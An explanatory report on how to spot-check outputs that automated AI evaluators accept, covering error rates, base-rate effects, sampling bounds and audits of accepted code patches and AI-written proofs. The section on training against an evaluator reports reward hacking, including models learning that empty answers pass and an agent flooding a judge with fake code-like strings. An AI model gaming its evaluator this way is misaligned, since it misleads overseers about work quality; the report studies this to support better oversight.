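# Spot-checking the outputs that AI evaluators accept

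## Evaluators, trusted references and the two kinds of error

AI evaluators are automated systems that accept or reject outputs, usually those of other AI systems. They mark answers on benchmarks, supply the rewards used to train language models, filter what reaches customers and decide which posts stay up on a platform. Organisations rely on them because there are far more outputs than people can read. But evaluators make mistakes, and nobody can tell from a list of accepted outputs which ones should have been rejected. A spot check determines this for one output at a time by having an expert, or some other procedure that is impractical to use on every output, judge it again.

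Suppose a company has a language model answer 10,000 questions about tax law. A second language model grades every answer as acceptable or not, and a tax lawyer has time to regrade 300. The company has to decide which 300 the lawyer should read, and what it can conclude from the lawyer's grades about the other 9,700.

*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of search over an AI assistant's past conversations, reports a small check of an automated grader. People regraded the answers to a simple random sample of 100 of the 877 requests that the grader had marked. In 99 cases both grades were definite, and they agreed in 92. In six of the seven disagreements, the grader had accepted an answer that the people thought wrong. In the seventh, it had rejected an answer that they thought right. Only the first kind of error affects someone who relies on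 accepted answers. To find the error rate among those answers, that person would divide six by how many of the 99 answers the grader accepted, which is fewer than 99 because it rejected at least one.

### What counts as an evaluator, an acceptance and a trusted reference

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic rewards in training and sorts evaluators by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. An execution-based checker runs the response, for instance a program against a set of tests. A model-based verifier is a model that reads the response and gives a verdict, and is usually called a "judge" when it is a language model. Moderation classifiers do the same job on a platform, scoring posts for things like hate speech.

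An acceptance is the evaluator's decision to pass an output as correct, safe or good enough. The decision usually depends on a rule or a score threshold, and somebody chose how strict to make it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between the two kinds of error with 115 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. A checker that required an exact match with the reference answer rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule that only required the answer to contain the reference rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

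The trusted reference is the costly judgment used to check the evaluator's decisions. Medicine calls this a reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. A tax lawyer is a reference standard but not a gold standard, because lawyers make mistakes. A later section discusses those mistakes. Until then, "good" and "bad" mean what the trusted reference would call good and bad.

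Reviewers who serve as a trusted reference also need to define "bad" before they start. In *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026), two engineers reviewed 610 pieces of code that an automatic check had passed because a number matched. Under a rule set in advance, they counted an output as a false acceptance if it failed at least one of five further checks, such as whether it had run the right solver and the solver had converged. The rule exempted code that differed only in style or method and still computed the intended quantity for the intended scenario. Without such a rule, the reviewers could have decided each unusual case either way after seeing it.

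Adding more judges does not produce a trusted reference, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

### The two-by-two table

Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the evaluator accepts it and whether it is good according to the trusted reference. Suppose 6,000 of the company's 10,000 answers are good. The evaluator accepts 90% of them and 15% of the bad ones.

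| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Rejected | 600 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Every basic rate is one number in this table divided by another.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (t) | good outputs as a share of all outputs | 6,000 / 10,000 = 60% |
| Pass rate | accepted outputs as a share of all outputs | 6,000 / 10,000 = 60% |
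| Sensitivity (s) | accepted outputs as a share of good ones | 5,400 / 6,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (a) | accepted outputs as a share of bad ones | 600 / 4,000 = 15% |
| False acceptance share | bad outputs as a share of accepted ones | 600 / 6,000 = 10% |
| Wrongful rejection share | good outputs as a share of rejected ones | 600 / 4,000 = 15% |

The false-positive rate and the false acceptance share are easy to confuse, since both start from the same 600 bad answers that got through. The false-positive rate divides them by all the bad answers. It describes the evaluator: shown a bad answer, how often does it say yes? The false acceptance share divides them by all the accepted answers, and describes the pile that the company is about to send out. A customer holding an accepted answer cares about the second number. Published evaluations of judges often report the first, or its complement,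 the specificity. (The complement of the false acceptance share goes by "precision" in computer science and "positive predictive value" in medicine. Content moderators often use "false positive" the other way round, for a harmless post that a classifier flags.)

Evaluators can make one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, people regraded GPT-4o's answers after a language-model judge had graded them. The judge and the people both passed 61.2% of the answers and both failed 27.1%. The judge alone passed 0.9%, and the people alone passed 10.8%. The judge therefore accepted 3.2% of the bad answers, and only 1.4% of the answers it accepted were bad, but 28.5% of the answers it rejected were good. Its pass rate of 62.1% is about ten points lower than GPT-4o's accuracy as graded by people, which was 72%.

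Unlike that strict judge, some evaluators are lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500 a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Not all learned verifiers are lenient. One in their survey had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% and rejected 39.2% of correct responses. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 language models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Every model leaned towards rejection, and the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and 4% to 21% of invalid ones. A low false-positive rate alone doesn't show that an evaluator is good, since one that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero.

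### Why the base rate matters

A simple formula links the two numbers. Of all outputs, a share ts is good and accepted, and a share (1 − t)a is bad and accepted. Together they make up the pass rate, ts + (1 − t)a, and the bad part of it is the false acceptance share:

false acceptance share = (1 − t)a / (ts + (1 − t)a)

With t = 0.60, s = 0.90 and a = 0.15 this is 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%.

The pass rate in the example equals the base rate, 60%, so a manager who compared the two would find nothing wrong. They match because the evaluator accepts 600 bad answers and rejects 600 good ones, but a tenth of the answers it accepts are still bad. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out when the errors cancel like this. In the notation used here, it happens at a base rate of a / (a + 1 − s), which is exactly 60% for this evaluator. At lower base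 rates the pass rate overstates the share of good answers, and at higher base rates it understates that share.

If only 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are good, perhaps because the questions are harder, and the evaluator's two rates stay the same, it accepts 1,800 good answers and 1,200 bad ones. The pass rate is 30%, although only 20% of the answers are good, and 40% of the accepted answers are bad. The table below adds a case in which nearly all the answers are good and one in which almost none are. "Agreement" is the share of the 10,000 answers on which the evaluator and the trusted reference give the same verdict.

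| Good outputs in 10,000 | Accepted | Bad among accepted | False acceptance share | Wrongful rejection share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 8,250 | 150 | 1.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 10% | 15% | 88% |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% | 2.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 1,575 | 1,485 | 94.3% | 0.1% | 85% |

Agreement barely changes from the top row to the bottom, while the false acceptance share rises from almost none to almost all. This is a good reason not to rely on agreement when deciding whether to drop human review. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the usual practice, in which experts rate a few conveniently chosen items and, once the judge's ratings agree well enough with theirs, the judge works alone. Kim objects that agreement also varies widely within one task, citing a comparison of experts and language models on 21 aspects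 of empathic communication in which weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Kim proposes that the judge rate every item and experts rate a planned subsample, with the experts' ratings kept in the final estimate.

The share of a test's positive results that are correct depends on how common the condition is. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) illustrates this with liver scans. Of 263 patients with an abnormal scan, 231 (88%) had abnormal livers, in a group where three patients in four did. If the same scan were used in a group where only one patient in four had the abnormality, the figure would drop to 45%. The effect can be as large for AI judges. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with images, and found a sensitivity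 of 0.844 and a false-positive rate of 0.402. At those rates, 24% of accepted answers are wrong when the model under test gets 60% right, and 53% are wrong when it gets 30% right. Both accuracies are within the range of the models tested in the paper.

When good outputs are rare, a higher false acceptance share wastes more expert time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies AI-written solutions to hard mathematical problems, where experts read every solution the evaluator passes. In this report's notation, the experts read 1 + (1 − t)a / (ts) passed candidates for each valid one they find. For the company's evaluator, that is 1.7 candidates at a base rate of 20% and 17.5 at 1%.

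An evaluator with a high false acceptance share can still be useful. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures an evaluator's benefit as the share of good outputs among the accepted ones minus the share among all outputs. By that measure, the company gains 30 percentage points at a base rate of 60% and 40 points at a base rate of 20%, even though 10% of the accepted outputs are bad in the first case and 40% in the second. The company cannot reduce the false acceptance share by generating more outputs. If it keeps drawing answers to a question until the evaluator accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is right cannot exceed one minus the false acceptance share, which Iyengar calls a precision ceiling.

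The discussion so far held s and a fixed while t changed, but in practice s and a change too. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a medical test. For language models, *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers recognise correct answers less reliably on harder problems and catch fewer of the errors that stronger models make. Gupta and Joshi cite a severe example of the second effect, in which the false-positive rate of a verifier working without reference answers rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model it was checking got stronger. A better model may therefore not reduce the false acceptance share. If the company's new model raised the base rate from 60% to 80% but its subtler mistakes raised the false-positive rate from 0.15 to 0.40, the false acceptance share would still be exactly 10%. The pass rate would be 80%, again equal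 to the true rate. A false acceptance share measured on last year's model, or on easier questions, is therefore a poor guide to this year's, and someone has to check the outputs now being accepted.

### Three purposes of checking

Which answers the lawyer should check depends on the company's goal. To measure the false acceptance share, the company has to select answers at random, and each accepted answer needs a known probability of selection (its inclusion probability). If the company draws 300 of the 6,000 accepted answers at random, about 30 will be bad. A later section covers how far that count may vary, which depends on sample size. Removing those 30 still leaves about 570 bad answers among the accepted ones, so measuring the share removes very few of them.

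A company that mainly wants to find and remove bad answers would send the lawyer those most likely to be bad, such as answers that the evaluator only just passed. Perhaps 150 of 300 such answers turn out to be bad. That is five times as many as a random sample would find, but the 50% rate applies only to those 300 answers. Tax authorities face the same conflict. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US Internal Revenue Service conducts research audits on a stratified random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and operational audits to collect money from people who have not complied. The research audits also supply data for the models that predict which returns are risky, although the agency did not design the sample to serve both purposes equally well.

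Checks can also deter. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, point out that an audit immediately corrects a tax return and may also change how the taxpayer files in later years. The later effect is harder to see because it requires a comparison with what the taxpayer would have done without the audit, so they used an experiment that assigned audits at random. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that compares tax administrations, adds that audits and automated checks need to be visible to deter. With AI evaluators, the party to deter may be a contractor who submits work, a user who posts content, or a model in training that earns reward for every accepted output. Such a party could take care only over the outputs it expects someone to check, so a deterrent check has to be hard to predict and carry a consequence. The lawyer's checks won't change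 how the company's tax model answers unless someone retrains it on the lawyer's grades.

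## What checks of accepted AI outputs have found

In 2026 several groups rechecked code and mathematical proofs that an automated evaluator had accepted. The share they judged wrong ranged from none to more than nine in ten, depending largely on how hard the tasks were and what each group counted as wrong.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code (a patch), and an automated grader accepts the patch if it passes a set of tests. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a review of 296 such patches by four maintainers of three open-source projects. The patches came from agents running on five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grader had accepted 265 of them and rejected the other 31, which came from a pilot and a later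 side check.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they do in ordinary code review, and decided whether they would merge each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and that people had written some of them, but did not say which. When several models had attempted the same problem, the maintainers saw the attempts in separate waves, and METR found no sign that their judgments became stricter or more lenient from one wave to the next.

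Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. On this adjusted scale, the grader's pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' merge rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches the grader accepted, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

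The adjustment is rough. The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so it could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, and METR's confidence intervals don't include that uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the AI patches look worse by comparison.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. A human developer who got such comments would revise the patch and resubmit it, but the agents had no chance to do so, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. The study also covers only one benchmark, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. It found little sign that the grader rejects valid patches. The 31 patches that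 had failed the grader covered 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems, although METR did not pick these patches at random.

Other researchers have rechecked accepted patches on the same benchmark using harder tests instead of maintainer review. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for every accepted patch, trying to distinguish it from the original human fix. A test counted against the patch only if the patch failed it and the human fix passed. This overturned 26.8% of the accepted patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The team read 100 of the newly rejected patches and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

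Harder tests can also reject good patches. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test required a detail specific to the human fix, which a different valid fix might lack. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 failures, but the count still depends on the assumptions in the revised tests. Earlier audits found fewer errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. More thorough checks find more errors, so the higher recent figures do not show that patches have got worse.

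An audit can also examine the tasks instead of the patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* looked for faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, and five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the share at 4.1%. These figures don't measure how many wrong patches were accepted. OpenAI also found many tasks with tests so strict that they reject working code, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

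### Proofs that pass an AI verifier

Checking a research-level proof can take a specialist days, so mathematicians who use AI on many problems at once need an automatic way to discard most of its output. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports every stage of such a screen. In December 2025, the team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the Gemini model, on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, also a language model, reads each proof as ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians then graded the proofs it had accepted.

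| Stage | Number | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers the verifier passed | 212 | |
| Answers graded, leaving out 12 ambiguous ones | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 technically correct answers that missed the question proved something Erdős had not meant to ask. Often the website or Erdős's paper had left out a condition, or Aletheia had used a different accepted meaning of a technical term, which made the problem trivial. Of the remaining 13 answers, five were apparently new full or partial solutions, and eight matched solutions already in the literature.

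Most of the mathematicians in the first round of grading were not specialists in the problems they read, and they put speed ahead of precision, so a few of the 137 "flawed" answers may be right. They narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. Nobody graded the problems on which the verifier passed nothing, so the study cannot show how many good answers the verifier rejected. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and the database's "open" label is unreliable.

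Aletheia did much better on easier problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia answered 29, and graders scored those answers at 96%. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with accuracy above 82% on those. These tests used a slightly different version of the underlying model, but the pattern matches what the base-rate formula predicts.

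Later screens of AI mathematics had lower error rates, though none of them is quite comparable. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran their system on about 3,800 open problems from research papers. Automatic screening and selection left 485 promising outputs for people to assess, and the team estimates that 214 of the problems were solved, which would mean that a little over half of the promising outputs failed. But the estimate relies partly on language-model judgments, so it is not a clean check of the screening. For one of the four collections of problems, the team counted only results that it had checked carefully and that the original papers' authors had confirmed. In that collection, 4 of the 41 promising outputs met both conditions.

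*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes proofs and a second, the critic, decides when a proof is finished. The team entered it in the second round of First Proof, a benchmark of research problems with unpublished solutions, and independent referees judged its proofs. The system produced a result for nine problems, and the critic made two clear errors on them. It accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support, and it rejected at every stage a proof that the referees judged correct apart from minor revisions. In the third round, with newer models, First Proof (2026) credited ProofCouncil with correct answers to nine of ten problems. That round deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to return nothing when they have no proof.

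Some checks find no false acceptances at all, as in *QED* (2026), where experts agreed with all 17 proofs that a verifier had accepted.

### What each study counts as wrong

The false acceptance share in the Erdős study is 68.5% if a wrong answer is one with a flawed proof, and 93.5% if it is one that fails to answer the intended question. The first figure is more useful for judging whether the verifier can follow an argument, and the second for judging whether it helps to solve open problems.

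METR also tried a looser standard, asking maintainers whether a patch was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap between grader and maintainers shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. But human-written patches also did better by this standard, with about 85% meeting it, and the adjusted results were much the same as before. The harder tests in *SWE-Proof* and *SWE-ABS* check only whether the code behaves correctly, not its style, which is one reason to expect them to overturn fewer patches than maintainers would.

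Partial solutions cause a similar difficulty. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, had three language models grade entries to a mathematics competition and compared the grades with human verdicts of "correct", "partial" or "major issues". For the computer code that entrants submitted to support their proofs, 23.6% of the models' verdicts were false positives. In most of these (19.7% of all verdicts), the human verdict was "partial", so they would not be false positives if partial solutions counted as good outputs. The share of acceptances that were false must be higher than 23.6%, because that figure is a share of all verdicts, including rejections. The human reviewers also read AI-written summaries before deciding, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

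Nie and colleagues ran their own AI checker on 11 preprints in which OpenAI claimed to have solved central problems in mathematics. The checker found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions all survived revision, so a reader who only wanted to know whether the theorems were true could have relied on all 11 accepted papers, even though each needed correcting by the standard of a journal referee.

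*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 written assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026. It found no confirmed substantive error in any principal result, although the assessments varied in depth and had only partly checked some of the results that the proofs depend on. OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October, withdrew three a day later over a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is at least that high, since the figure counts only errors found within days, and OpenAI warned that unverified results might contain more.

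### Retrying until the evaluator accepts

Many AI systems keep trying until the evaluator accepts an answer. Suppose the company's model does this with 2,000 tax questions. Half are routine, and each attempt at one has a 90% chance of being right. The other half are hard, and each attempt has a 1% chance. As before, the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones.

| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | False acceptance share |
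|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions, one attempt each | 810 | 15 | 1.8% |
| Hard questions, one attempt each | 9 | 149 | 94.3% |
| All questions, one attempt each | 819 | 164 | 17% |
| Routine questions, retrying until accepted | 982 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Hard questions, retrying until accepted | 57 | 943 | 94.3% |
| All questions, retrying until accepted | 1,039 | 961 | 48% |

Retrying raises the share of accepted answers that come from hard questions, but it doesn't change the false acceptance share for either type of question. With one attempt each, the evaluator rejects most answers to hard questions, so only 158 of the 983 accepted answers come from them. With retrying, every hard question eventually gets an accepted answer, after about six attempts on average, and hard questions account for half of the accepted answers. The company gains 220 right answers and about 800 wrong ones, and the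 list of accepted answers doesn't show which are which unless someone has recorded the number of attempts.

*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already described a limit like Iyengar's precision ceiling, mainly for programs that imperfect tests accept.

The table assumes that the evaluator's errors on successive attempts are independent. In practice, an evaluator may miss the same mistake every time, so it may accept a wrong answer quickly on some questions and never on others.

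In Aletheia, one part writes a solution, the verifier comments on it, and another part revises it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. Excluding 12 ambiguous answers, Aletheia did not return a technically correct solution for 625 Erdős problems. For 137 of these (22%), it returned a wrong solution that the verifier had approved. This rate is per problem after all retries, so the verifier's false-positive rate on a single attempt was probably lower.

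Revising a proof in response to an evaluator's comments can be worse than starting afresh. The revisions remove the mistakes that the evaluator can detect and leave in the ones it cannot, so a wrong proof that has been revised several times is harder for that evaluator to catch than a wrong first draft. Schmitt and colleagues saw something like this on one First Proof problem. A critic with a memory of the earlier drafts accepted seven intermediate versions of an incomplete proof, while critics without that history rejected all seven.

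More rounds with similar evaluators may not help either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with leading models found no error. The checker that Nie and colleagues built then found one using an older model, though the proof could be repaired. The most likely explanation is the checker's different way of searching, which first collects possible errors from every part of a proof and then examines each one separately.

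### Training against an evaluator

Training can have a stronger effect than retrying, because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many answers, a program or another model accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted kinds of answer more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out the problem formally. Training maximises the pass rate, which is the probability of acceptance, ts + (1 − t)a. This rises if the model gives more right answers (a higher t) or if its wrong answers become more likely to be accepted (a higher a).

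For the company's evaluator, with s = 0.90, a = 0.15 and a base rate of 60%, the pass rate starts at 60%. Suppose training raises it to 80%. The pass rate alone would not show the company whether the gain came from more right answers or from more wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. If it all came from right answers, the base rate has risen from 60% to about 87%, and the false acceptance share has fallen from 10% to 2.5%. If it all came from accepted wrong answers, the false-positive rate has risen from 0.15 to 0.65, and the false acceptance share has risen from 10% to 32.5%.

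Researchers disagree about how evaluator errors typically affect training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in the literature. In one, training tolerates a good deal of evaluator error, and any exploitation of the evaluator was already present in the model before training. In the other, training amplifies false acceptances that were initially rare.

How much an evaluator's errors harm training seems to depend largely on whether they follow a pattern that the model can learn. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped the reward at random for up to 40% of questions. Most models still learned, though more slowly, since random errors gave them no pattern to exploit. In another experiment in their survey, the model found on its own a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepted. Performance collapsed in five of ten training runs on mathematics problems,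 and 88% of the false acceptances were empty outputs.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, reports a similar case. During training, an agent learned to fill its actions with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the language-model judge, which passed them. The developers added a check on the style of the output, and the exploit stopped working. A spot check would have exposed either case quickly, because a person can easily recognise that an empty answer or a page of irrelevant code is wrong.

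Other false acceptances are less obvious and grow gradually. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini awarding credit for each item on a list of criteria. A panel of reference judges then reassessed the credit. The rate of incorrect credit, which the panel would have withheld, began near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training. Models of three sizes showed the same pattern. For one of these models, the panel's scores for answer quality peaked partway through training with GPT-4o-mini but kept improving to the end with a stronger judge. A better evaluator therefore delays or reduces the problem.

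The panel was also made up of evaluators, so some of its verdicts may have been wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a task with an exact verifier. It trained a model on the verdicts of deliberately weakened verifiers and used the exact one to score every output during training. With one lenient verifier, the model ended up with a lower true score than a model trained on exact rewards in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The models had only 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

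If the evaluator's error rates are known, the reward can be corrected for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive one such correction. In the notation used here, it replaces the reward R, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, with (R − a) / (s − a), which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The correction improved the trained models in their experiments. But it requires a value for a, the rate at which the evaluator accepts wrong answers, and training tends to raise that rate. If the model is learning to exploit the evaluator, a value measured before training will soon be too low, so someone has to keep checking accepted outputs during training.

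## How many accepted outputs to check at random

The simplest way to measure the false acceptance share is to check a random sample in which every accepted output has the same chance of selection. For the company with 6,000 accepted tax answers and a lawyer who can read 300, that chance is 5%. The number of checks needed depends mostly on how low a false acceptance share the company wants to demonstrate, and hardly at all on the number of accepted answers.

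### Drawing the sample and computing the share

The company first finalizes the list of accepted answers. If it keeps adjusting the evaluator or regenerating answers while the lawyer reads, the lawyer's grades will apply to an outdated list. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) measured how often an AI verifier accepts faulty proofs, and froze the verifier's prompts and settings, the outputs and the sampling before looking at any human label.

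A random number generator then picks 300 answers from the list. Taking every 20th answer from a random starting point also gives each one a 5% chance, but the sample can be unrepresentative if the list has a repeating pattern, such as when every 20th question comes from the same client. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, also lists haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any deliberate pattern. Nobody can calculate each item's chance of selection in a haphazard sample, so the formulas below don't apply to it.

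The lawyer should grade the answers without knowing the evaluator's verdicts. A lawyer who knows that the evaluator accepted every answer in the sample already knows the verdicts, so the company can mix in some rejected answers, as long as it leaves those out of the count.

Checkers may be unable to tell whether some answers are correct, perhaps because a document is missing. The US government's audit office, GAO (2026), tells auditors in its *Financial Audit Manual* to examine such an item another way and, if that fails, to count it as an error. They may draw a replacement only when the test doesn't apply to the item, as with a properly voided cheque. Rules for doubtful cases can matter more than sample size. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certified 105 answers to difficult exam questions. Two language models then graded the answers. On a strict reading 96 were correct, and on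 a favourable one all 105 were, so the false acceptance share was 8.6% or zero.

If the lawyer finds 30 bad answers among the 300, the estimated share is 10%. If the true share is p, the chance of finding exactly j bad answers in n checks is C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, is the range of true shares compatible with the result under this formula. Here it runs from 6.8% to 14.0%, or from about 410 to 840 bad answers among the 6,000. If the true share were 6.8%, a sample of 300 would contain 30 or more bad answers only 2.5% of the time. If it were 14.0%, a sample would contain 30 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

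The 95% means that if the company drew many samples, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. It is not the probability that the true share lies in this particular interval.

Many published error bars instead use a normal approximation, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that with fewer than a few hundred items this usually makes the interval much too narrow. For two bad answers in 59, the approximation gives −1.2% to 8.0%, while the exact interval is 0.4% to 11.7%. When there are no bad answers, the approximate interval has zero width, as *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) points out. Three clean checks would then seem to prove that an evaluator never accepts a bad answer. The exact interval is often slightly wider than necessary.

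Software can do much of this work. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a tool for labelling the actions of fictional characters with a language model, shows a reviewer 100 randomly chosen labels by default and reports the results with intervals. In its worked example, the reviewer judged 95% of the labels completely correct, with an interval of 89% to 98%. That figure leaves out actions the model failed to label, just as a sample of accepted answers leaves out those wrongly rejected.

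### When every check is clean

Suppose the lawyer reads n answers and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of bad answers is p, each randomly chosen answer is good with probability 1 − p, and all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Unlike the interval above, the bound is one-sided. It puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end because the company only wants to know how high the share could be.

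The table gives this bound for clean samples and for samples with one or two bad answers. The last two columns show how many checks the company would have to plan to rule out a share of 5% or 1%.

| Bad answers found | Upper bound after 59 checks | Upper bound after 300 checks | Checks to exclude 5% | Checks to exclude 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.6% | 93 | 473 |
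| 2 | 10.3% | 2.1% | 124 | 628 |

A company that plans 59 checks and finds one bad answer can't read 34 more and use the figure for 93 checks. If 5% of the accepted answers are bad, the company has a 4.8% probability of passing by finding no bad answers in 59 checks. Allowing another 34 checks after one bad answer raises the probability of passing to 7.5%. GAO tells auditors not to use its sampling tables to evaluate items they add after a sample has failed. A later section covers methods that allow for checking the results more than once.

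A similar problem arises if the company uses the lawyer's grades both to choose the evaluator's threshold and to certify the result, because the threshold that looks best may have done well by chance. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, addresses this by splitting the 5% risk equally among the 315 acceptance rules it compares. Ruling out an error share of 5% then takes 171 accepted items with no errors, instead of 59.

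Similar answers can also make a sample less informative than it looks. If the company draws individual answers at random from a fixed list, the bound holds for that list even if many of the answers are alike. But it may not hold for future answers or for a sample drawn in whole groups of related answers. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that documents with the same author, or generated from related prompts, can invalidate the calculation. If the lawyer checks 300 answers that are ten near-copies each of 30 originals, she has in effect made only 30 checks.

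The size of the accepted pile matters only when the sample covers a good part of it. If 59 checks find no bad answers, they rule out a 5% error rate whether the evaluator accepted 6,000 answers or six million. GAO's tables are for populations of more than 5,000 items, and GAO considers the effect of a smaller population generally small unless the sample exceeds a tenth of it. In a pile of 100 answers, 45 checks that find no errors rule out five or more bad answers, because that many are unlikely to all be among the 55 left unread. This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which applies because the lawyer never draws the same answer twice.

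### Published claims of perfect precision

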